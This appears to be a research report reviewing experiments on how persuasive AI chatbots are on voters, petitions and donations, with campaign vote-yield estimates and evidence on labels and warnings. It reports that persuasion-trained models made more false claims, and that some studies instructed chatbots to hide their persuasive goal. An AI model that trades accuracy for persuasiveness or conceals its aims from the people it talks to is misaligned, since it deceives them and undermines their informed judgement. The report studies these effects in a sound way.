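Chatbots had much larger effects on a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues tested about 500 people, this time with a control group. Among strong opponents, a chatbot that argued for the measure raised support by 14.8 points out of 100 (6.0 to 23.7). Among strong supporters, one that argued against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The remaining participants talked to a chatbot that argued for or against the measure, and support differed by 22.7 points between the two groups, an average of about 11 per chatbot.

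Most people had probably thought very little about psychedelics, but nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump. So in the simple model of considerations described earlier, a new argument about Trump should have much less effect than one about psychedelics.

Americans' opinions were already quite fixed before the conversation. Lin and colleagues' statistical model, which relied mainly on people's first answers, explained 94% of the variation in Americans' answers after the conversation, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. The American answers also had a standard deviation of about 41 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest possible value is 50, when half the people choose 0 and half choose 100, so many Americans must have started near one end or the other.

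Party labels can't explain the whole difference between countries, since Canadian and Polish candidates have parties too. Voters' familiarity with the candidates may explain more. Mark Carney became leader of Canada's Liberals less than two months before the election, and Karol Nawrocki had never held elected office. The experiments didn't all use the same chatbots, but that probably matters less, because the three models in the Canadian experiment had similar effects.

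### Which changes make an AI more persuasive

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. This reduced the gap in preference from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The chatbot that argued for Nawrocki without facts moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Telling the Polish chatbots not to personalise their arguments reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

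*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make an AI more persuasive. Its experiments were much larger, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The useful methods included teaching a model to imitate persuasive conversations and using a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best. Better instructions made models up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising messages or using a larger model made less difference. According to Vargiu and Nai, ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points.

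The most effective instruction told the model to rely on information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, note that it added 2.26 points to the effect of a plain instruction to persuade. If that was the 27% gain, the plain instruction moved opinions by about 8.4 points. Adding both gains gives

$$8.4 \times 1.51 \times 1.27 \approx 16$$

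points. That is also the average effect that Vargiu and Nai report for a model that used every available method at once. Among people who disagreed at the start, the same model moved opinions by 26 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on elections, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pushed to supply more and more facts may run short of true ones. In the election experiments, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, but in Canada and Poland they were about as persuasive as the chatbots for rival candidates.

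### AI against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues compared AI directly with a human campaign message. In August 2025, they asked online participants whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds, in which a human advocate made the case, increased the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points. Talking with one of four chatbots increased it by 20.3 points on average. These changes in the share who agree aren't directly comparable with movements along a 100-point scale.

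The researchers also planned to test a video about the minimum wage, but a fault made it appear as a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants, which put the video's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the video or the chatbot within the same experiment.

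The chatbots typically wrote about 614 words, several times as many as a speaker can say in a minute. The study therefore shows that a long conversation persuades more people than a short video, but not that the AI made better arguments. In the 2024 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, interactive conversations with GPT-4 weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic written message, so replying to someone may matter less than having time to tell them more.

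### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had the same amount of time. British participants held text conversations about one of ten policy issues, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured how much opinions moved relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

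| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament had selected roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

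Forty-three debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5). The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The difference between them was then 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds.

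The AI may therefore have had little advantage in skill. It wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, while a coached debater wrote fewer than 300. The debaters had to type every message and couldn't paste in prepared text. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, a canvasser who talked for half of a 14-minute visit could say about 1,000 words, so the AI's lead might be much smaller in person. But spoken conversation differs in other ways too, and none of these experiments compared the AI with a canvasser on the doorstep.

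### Does the number of claims explain the effect?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it gave people more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also seemed unable to tell which persuaders were inaccurate, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

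The return from extra claims seems to shrink. Slowing the AI down cost it 4.2 points while cutting its claims by about two-thirds. If the whole loss came from having fewer claims, the effect of doubling their number is

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6$$

points. At that rate, an AI would need more than 500 claims in one conversation to gain another 10 points, and few people would read that many. An AI could still improve by choosing better claims, but adding more of them would soon stop helping.

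The experiment doesn't prove that claims cause persuasion, because slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and made people wait. Claims predicted persuasion better than word counts did, but nobody randomised the two separately. The ban on the AI using facts in the Canadian and Polish experiments is stronger evidence that facts matter, although Chen and colleagues argue that such a ban could make a model worse in other ways.

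Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to rely on information didn't work for every model. In a second study in November 2025, the instruction raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions moved most in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and least where it rebutted what people said. These are correlations, and a chatbot might suggest an action because the person already seems to agree. Still, the results suggest that claims help when they fit the conversation, and that telling a model to provide more of them can make it less persuasive.

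### How much is left after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the three studies of opinions the same questions again. By then, 5 to 10 months had passed since the conversations, most often about 10. The table shows the effects among the 2,782 people who answered:

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
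|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

At follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk by about 85%. Its lead over the humans had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4), which was still distinguishable from chance. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up. About two-thirds of the original participants took part, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for those who didn't return.

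An effect of 1.9 points ten months after a single conversation is still notable. People were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because they would have had little reason to keep that up for so long. But a campaign that measured only the immediate effect would overestimate the lasting change almost sevenfold.

The American voters in the election experiment answered again more than a month after their conversations, and Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the immediate change in preference remained. They estimated this by testing whether the people whose answers changed most right after the conversation were also furthest from their original answers a month later.

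This method can show persistence where there is none. If someone answers the first question carelessly and the next two carefully, her opinion will seem to have changed and stayed changed, even if the chatbot had no effect. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The simulations they used to check the method include no careless first answers.

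Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly is safer. A month later, the gap in preference between them was about 26% of its original size, or three-quarters of a point, and Lin and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero. The effect of a single chatbot would be less than half a point. The stated votes are harder to interpret, because the gap in support for Harris was still 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5), about as large as on the first day, but the gap in support for Trump had disappeared.

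If only a third of an effect survived each month, nothing measurable would remain after ten months. The British results suggest that fading slows, or that opinions on issues last longer than preferences between candidates. The AI that told immigrants' stories in Costello and colleagues' trial also had an effect on prejudice five weeks later. But neither of the other two studies included a follow-up survey within the first month, so they can't show how much of the effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign would remain on election day.

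### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Voting takes effort as well as an opinion, so it matters whether AI can get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate web page and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used different instructions and included two newer models.

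But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second, and found no significant correlation between the two effects. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine all the strategies.

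This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, which differed little in how many signatures they won, the study could have missed even a strong correlation. The poor result for facts is more informative because the researchers had seen the same pattern in the first experiment and planned to test it again.

Opinions moved most among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures rose most among those who already did. So an AI may win votes partly by getting existing supporters to turn out, as the American chatbots seemed to do. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss this effect. They might also be misleading about which chatbot would win the most votes, since the most convincing one may not be the best at getting supporters to vote.

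AI also did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give money. In the last of the four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They talked with either an AI or a canvasser from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased donations by an average of 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

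Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are easy to do on the spot. A vote usually comes later, after people have heard from the other side, and none of these experiments checked whether anyone voted.

### How the experiments affect the estimates

Participants were paid to have the conversation, so the estimates are probably too high for people who aren't. Payment may also exaggerate the AI's lead over humans, because that lead seems to depend on long messages, and someone who skims the first reply and leaves won't take in 37 claims.

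People who agree to take part may also be easier for an AI to persuade. In Canada, general trust in AI was the best predictor of how far people moved, and those who trusted it more moved further. In Poland, effects were smaller among older people. These patterns are tentative because Lin and colleagues looked for them after the experiment, but they suggest that the average effect would be smaller among voters who distrust AI or rarely use it.

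Forewarning may instead have lowered the estimates. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. If that put them on their guard, an AI that hid its purpose could have a larger effect. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, and in the contest with debaters, participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Those experiments found large effects, but they used different subjects and models, so comparing them with the election experiments doesn't show how much a warning matters.

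Because people were asked right after the conversation, the estimates are almost certainly higher than the effect on a later vote would be. The surveys done months later partly correct for this on issues, but the only later survey on candidates was too small to show whether any of the chatbots' effect on preferences had lasted.

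## How much of the AI effect would survive in a real campaign?

Very little of the AI effect would survive at the reply rates that campaigns reported in 2026. Under mid-range assumptions, one firm's 3 million AI text messages would have gained about 175 votes, mainly because just over 1% of the texts started a conversation. The number of votes gained would grow in proportion to replies, so the small total reflects the difficulty of starting conversations more than any weakness in the AI's arguments.

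### From a text message to a vote

A campaign has to get through several steps that the experiments skipped, and the votes it gains are roughly

$$V = N \times r \times e \times a \times s \times k$$

Here $N$ is the number of contacts, $r$ is the share that lead to a conversation, and $e$ is the immediate effect on votes in an experiment. The last three terms are the shares of that effect that remain after allowing for shorter attention ($a$), fading before election day ($s$) and the opponent's response ($k$).

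Because the terms multiply, one small number makes the result small. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1% of them reply and the conversation moves their votes by 5 points, the campaign gains 50 votes, even if nothing reduces the effect afterwards. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. They pointed out that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance.

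### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Most campaigns seem to have used AI behind the scenes in 2026, for work such as drafting fundraising appeals and analysing data, according to a review of California's primary by Higher Ground Labs (2026), an investor in campaign technology. But some also used language models to text voters. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, as a Republican strategist explains in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

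Convos, a company that sells this service, limits its AI to material the campaign supplies. The system also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Another firm, Vector Political, says it has trained its AI in deep canvassing. Both companies describe their methods in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which also gives the first two sets of figures below. The third set comes from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

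| Sender | Texts or recipients | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, various campaigns | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 conversations | 1.2% |
| Ace Parsi, candidate for Congress in West Virginia | 23,000 texts | About 400 conversations | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million recipients | Over 10,000 replies | 0.9% |

These figures come from the campaigns and firms themselves, and they aren't always consistent. Vector's Marty Santalucia told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond. At that rate, the 2.5 million texts the firm had sent by then would have drawn at least 125,000 responses, but he counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The firm may not count brief replies, such as requests to stop, as conversations, or it may have texted many people more than once.

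Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts, and he told CBS News that a similar share stay in the conversation for at least an hour. An hour of texting may include long gaps, so people may be paying attention for only part of it.

Defend Our Courts supported Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in Wisconsin, by using Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Taylor won by a large margin, but without a control group, the win doesn't show that the texts worked. Even if 10,000 people had switched sides, the statewide margin would have changed by only 20,000 votes.

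Reply rates could also fall as more campaigns adopt the method. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told KERA News that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubts that AI can "rescue channels that people already hate".

### What 35,000 conversations might be worth

The table applies three sets of assumptions to Vector's 35,000 conversations. None of the percentages comes from a real campaign. The table also leaves out the opponent's response, which the report covers later.

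| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on votes in an experiment | 1 point | 3 points | 7 points |
| Share left after shorter attention | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Share left on election day | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| Votes gained from 35,000 conversations | 7 | 175 | 2,450 |
| Texts sent for each vote gained | 430,000 | 17,000 | 1,200 |

The low effect is close to one chatbot's effect in the 2024 American presidential race, and the high effect is close to the largest estimate from Poland. The low case for attention assumes that exchanges of fewer than ten texts have no effect. That may be too pessimistic, because the American experiment had only three rounds of messages. The middle case for decay uses the one-third figure that Lin and colleagues reported after a month, while the high case assumes that everyone votes right after the conversation.

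People who reply to a campaign's text may also differ from people who join a paid study. Some already support the candidate, so the AI can't change their votes, though it might persuade them to turn out. Others may reply only to complain. But an undecided voter with a question about a little-known judge could be easier to persuade than the average study participant.

The calculation also leaves out what a campaign learns from the conversations. Parsi's campaign received every transcript, and he called voters the AI had scored as strongly opposed to him. If this information helps a campaign decide whom to visit and what to say, it could be worth more than the votes the AI wins directly, but nobody seems to have measured that.

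The reply rate makes the biggest difference. Canvassers in the New Haven turnout trial spoke to about 28% of the people assigned to them. If 28% of Vector's texts had led to conversations, the middle estimate would rise from 175 votes to 4,200, with no improvement in the AI.

### Exposure and persuasiveness

The 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that differences in audience size generally affect a message's total impact more than differences in persuasiveness. Digital content with high exposure often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

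Campaign advertisements can differ far more in how often they are shown than in how persuasive they are. Hewitt and colleagues' estimates imply that the best of 20 presidential advertisements in 2020 would be less than twice as persuasive as the average. But Acronym's online advertisements appeared about 1,500 times as often as those in the trial by Coppock, Green and Porter. A conversation with an AI moved American votes about twice as much as a presidential advertisement shown in a survey, so a campaign would lose that advantage if fewer than half as many people had the conversation as saw the advertisement.

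Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. They note that a 14-minute conversation is hard to get without paying people. They add that websites and messaging services may tighten their checks on who is using them, which would stop some persuasive AI from reaching its audience.

However, exposure varies so much partly because some advertisers spend far more than others. A campaign with a fixed budget can't choose to reach 100 times more people, and it may gain more by testing its advertisements, as in the simulation by Hewitt and colleagues.

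The messages that attract the largest audiences may be less persuasive. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012) found in randomised tests that commercial video advertisements with more views did less to make people want to buy the product. But the loss in persuasiveness would have to be enormous to cancel out the larger audience. An advertisement that reaches 100 times as many people and is half as persuasive still has 50 times the total effect.

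### The cost of a vote

Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on exposure. They first ran two survey experiments with 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude, which turned out to be about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, both raised support for giving illegal immigrants lower college tuition by about 13 points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then recruited people to talk to a chatbot in three ways, and divided the cost of each conversation by the 5-point lasting effect:

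| Method of recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per "vote" |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| A website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues estimated that winning a vote with YouTube advertisements costs $100, which makes AI look cheaper. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole survey effect in a real campaign while the advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, a difference they acknowledge. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for the advertisements, which would reduce the cost to about $7 a vote. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 a vote.

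That is probably too harsh on the chatbot, since people who choose to have a conversation are paying attention, while people waiting for an advertisement to finish may not be. Still, AI's price advantage depends on treating chatbots and advertisements differently. The "votes" are also changes of opinion on a tuition policy, and few of them would change which candidate anyone chooses.

The method would also be hard to expand. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, about the same as the reply rate for campaign texts. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to half of American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, again assuming the whole effect survived.

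There seems to be no reliable estimate of canvassing's cost per vote to compare with these figures. Late personal contact in American general elections may have almost no effect, in which case the cost per vote has no upper limit.

Television offers a rough comparison. The simulation by Hewitt and colleagues assumed that television ads add one vote to a candidate's margin for every $200 spent. If the 175 people in the middle estimate all switched from the opponent, the margin would change by 350 votes, which would cost $70,000 on television. Vector's texts would therefore be a better buy only if they cost less than about 2.3 cents each, including the AI.

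### A campaign in Houston that failed after similar messages worked in surveys

A survey effect can also disappear in a campaign that doesn't need anyone to reply. Before the 2024 presidential election, a public information campaign in the Houston area tried to increase trust in elections. It targeted about 148,000 voters whom a statistical model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust how officials run elections. From late September until the last days before the vote, a randomly chosen half of them received online videos, texts, cable television spots, display ads and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections.

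The campaign didn't increase turnout or general confidence in elections, and it didn't reduce beliefs about how often non-citizens vote illegally, according to *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, Scimex's description of the 2026 analysis by Thad Kousser and colleagues. Trust in postal voting may have risen slightly.

Similar messages had done much better in surveys. In one study that Scientific American describes, 19.5% of the control group believed false statements, compared with 10.6% of people who had read a simple explanation. Realistic messages don't remove the difference between surveys and the field either. *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization* describes survey experiments with videos that state and local election officials had produced, but researchers still had to show people the videos.

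The Houston result doesn't rule out a small gain in trust. Researchers measured trust among about 6,400 voters, so for a question that splits people evenly, the confidence interval would extend roughly 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. The campaign also targeted people who were especially likely to be suspicious, whereas surveys often include people who are easier to reassure. Low exposure and a resistant audience could both have contributed to the lack of a clear gain.

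An earlier trial shows that such messages can work in the field. In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, a trial of 14,000 people, Cao and Athey (2024) told voters about the role of both parties in overseeing the 2022 midterms. Trust rose by 5 points, but turnout fell by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. A campaign that measured only opinions would have missed the fall in turnout. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured voters felt less need to vote.

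Anyone who replies to an AI has at least noticed the message, which is an advantage over the Houston postcards. But most people don't reply, so a campaign that switches from postcards to AI texts may still lose its audience, only at the reply stage instead.

### The opponent's response

An opponent could warn voters about persuasive AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the conversation reduced the AI's effect by about 46% in two experiments with about 3,200 Americans in total. If everyone in the middle estimate received and absorbed such a warning, the gain would fall from 175 votes to about 95.

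A rival campaign can't see who is texting with an AI, so it would have to warn everybody, and voters could ignore its warnings as easily as any other campaign message. Private conversations are also harder to rebut than television advertisements, because the rival doesn't know what the AI told each voter. The rival could use its own chatbot, but most voters would ignore that too.

### Testing AI contact with real votes

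No published randomised trial appears to have measured the effect of AI contact on how people vote in an election, or on how they later say they voted. The midterms on 3 November could provide the first results.

Texting a random half of the electorate and comparing the two halves would not detect the effect at current reply rates. The middle estimate is 175 votes from 3 million texts, or an average of 0.006 percentage points per text. To measure an effect that small, researchers would need more than 500 million people in each group, about twice the adult population of the United States.

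Researchers could do much better by copying Working America's placebo visits. Once a voter replied, the system would randomly assign her to a persuasive AI or one that only explained how to vote. If 35,000 people took part and a fifth of them answered a survey after the election, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points. That is small enough to detect the 7-point effect in the high case, but not the half-point effect per conversation in the middle case. Researchers could measure turnout without a survey for everyone they could match to public voting records.

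## Do audiences learn to resist persuasion?

In experiments, telling people what an AI is trying to do reduces its effect on their opinions by about a quarter to a half. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether people learn to resist a persuasive AI on their own, after many conversations.

If people become more sceptical as persuaders improve, their wariness could act as a ceiling on persuasion, and an AI with better arguments might win over few extra voters. Most experiments couldn't detect this because they measured a single conversation with an AI that participants had no history with.

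### Four ways to resist

Older theories of persuasion mostly ignored what audiences know about persuaders. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. For example, a viewer who knows that advertisers use puppies to win affection may see the puppy in an ad as a sales technique and stop finding it charming.

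This knowledge can make people more hostile, but the four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* suggest that it can also make a persuader more credible. For instance, a voter who knows that many canvassers do it for the money might trust a volunteer more.

People can resist persuasion in several ways, which *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) brings together from psychology, marketing and political communication. The easiest is to discount the source, which takes only a quick judgement that the speaker is biased or ignorant. Arguing back takes more effort, but it is easier when people know in advance that someone will try to persuade them, especially if they have time to think of objections.

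People may also resent being pressured, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Phrases such as "No other conclusion makes any sense" can make people angry enough to move in the opposite direction. Finally, people can avoid the message. Shoppers cross the street to get away from salespeople, and eye-tracking research shows that web users avoid looking at banner ads. In principle, a better argument can overcome the first three kinds of resistance, but it can't overcome avoidance because the person never hears it.

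### Why a skilled persuader should be less convincing

A good argument is evidence for a claim only if it would be harder to find one for a false claim. Suppose a voter thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. An ordinary speaker can produce a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After hearing a convincing argument, the voter should believe the claim with probability

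$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

Now suppose a much more skilful speaker can produce one for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The same argument should then move the voter only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 51\%$$

If the speaker could argue equally well for anything, the voter should stay at 50%. In this example, greater skill makes the speaker almost useless as a guide to the truth, so a voter who understood that would hardly respond.

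But the voter has to know how skilful the speaker is. Someone who mistakes the second speaker for the first will still move to 80%. If an AI's skill grows faster than people realise, it could therefore persuade them far more than it should.

The example also assumes that the voter can judge an argument only by how convincing it sounds, but some arguments rest on facts she can check. If a supporting official statistic exists for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, seeing one should raise her belief to about 86%, no matter who quotes it. Even a perfectly rational audience would therefore keep learning from a skilled persuader who gave checkable facts. Checking facts protects an audience less against an AI that can search thousands of statistics, since it may find a true but misleading one for almost any claim.

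### Does wariness grow over time?

People learn more about how persuasion works as they get older and see more marketing. According to Fransen and colleagues, deceptive advertising also makes people more sceptical of unrelated advertisements from other companies.

The clearest long-term change is that fewer people respond at all. The Pew Research Center reported that the response rate to its telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Caller ID and the spread of automated calls probably explain part of this fall, and pollsters weren't trying to persuade anyone. But campaigns also need people to answer, and a Democratic digital organiser said in 2026 that overuse had spoiled political texting too.

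There is less evidence that people stop believing sources they have chosen. For example, the effect of Fox News on votes didn't wear off between 2000 and 2004. Audiences may therefore adapt mainly by avoiding unwanted contact. Such avoidance would limit an AI that texts strangers much more than a chatbot that voters already consult.

### Labels, warnings and disclosures

Telling people that an AI wrote a message makes little difference to how much it persuades them. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages that GPT-4o had written about four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Each message was labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, or had no label. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the AI label changed this by 0.1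 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment that seems to contradict this, in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they had an AI label. But people's ratings of an argument don't reliably show how much it changes their opinions, so both results could be right.

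A label may fail because it reveals nothing about motive. Labels disclosing that a company paid for the content have more effect. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers and found that such disclosures increased resistance and lowered people's opinion of the brand.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this difference with 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". One group saw a prominent AI label. Another saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide its persuasive goal. The control group saw neither.

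The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of every group realised that they had talked to an AI. European Union law has required roughly the same disclosure since August 2026. Chatbot providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but not what the AI is trying to achieve.

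*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Orchinik and Rand, found that even a general warning cut an AI's persuasive effect by about 46%. The warning told participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models' answers may be selective. Adding which side the AI would take made no clear further difference.

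The size of that reduction is uncertain. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the AI's effect by about 2 points. Opinions in the control groups had moved by 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half. But the two averages weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 has a wide interval, from 0.5 to 16.3.

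Politicians may also warn people about an AI by accusing it of favouring the other side. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a common economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about the political donations of Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The first version reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 23%, and the stronger one reduced it by 28%.

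| What people learned first | Source | Reduction in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| AI may be biased, but developers try to correct this | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| The AI favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% to 28% |
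| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| The AI's persuasive instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |

These experiments differ in their subjects and models, so the exact ranking may not hold. But the pattern fits the persuasion knowledge model, because people responded to information about motives and largely ignored information about the technology.

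Participants resisted mainly by arguing. People who had read the stronger claim of bias wrote more and disputed more of what ChatGPT told them. People who had seen the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing, but their anger didn't clearly rise. This suggests resentment played little part, perhaps because the chatbots were polite. Both experiments required people to stay for two or three rounds, so neither could measure how many would otherwise have ignored the chatbot or left at once.

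The protection may also wear off as people get used to a disclosure, and a dishonest campaign could misstate its aims. Researchers have studied a more thorough defence called inoculation, in which people hear a weak form of an argument and a rebuttal before they meet the full version. Fransen and colleagues cite evidence that inoculation works better when people can talk about it afterwards. But it would be hard to prepare voters for every argument an AI might use, since it can make dozens of claims in one conversation.

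### Can people tell when an AI is wrong?

Wariness is most useful against false claims, but people seem to have trouble spotting them. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between a persuader's share of false claims and people's sense that the persuader had lied, so one explained about 0.25% of the variation in the other. People's sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

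The correlation may slightly understate people's ability to spot false claims. Participants could have noticed an error but considered it an honest mistake, and errors by the automated fact-checker would weaken the correlation. Participants also had no particular reason to look anything up. Still, these results provide little evidence that people would catch a false claim during an ordinary conversation.

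In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool. He thinks humans must have evolved ways to check what they hear, because they would have stopped listening to others if believing them had regularly caused harm. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier cites the poor record of propaganda and election campaigns as evidence.

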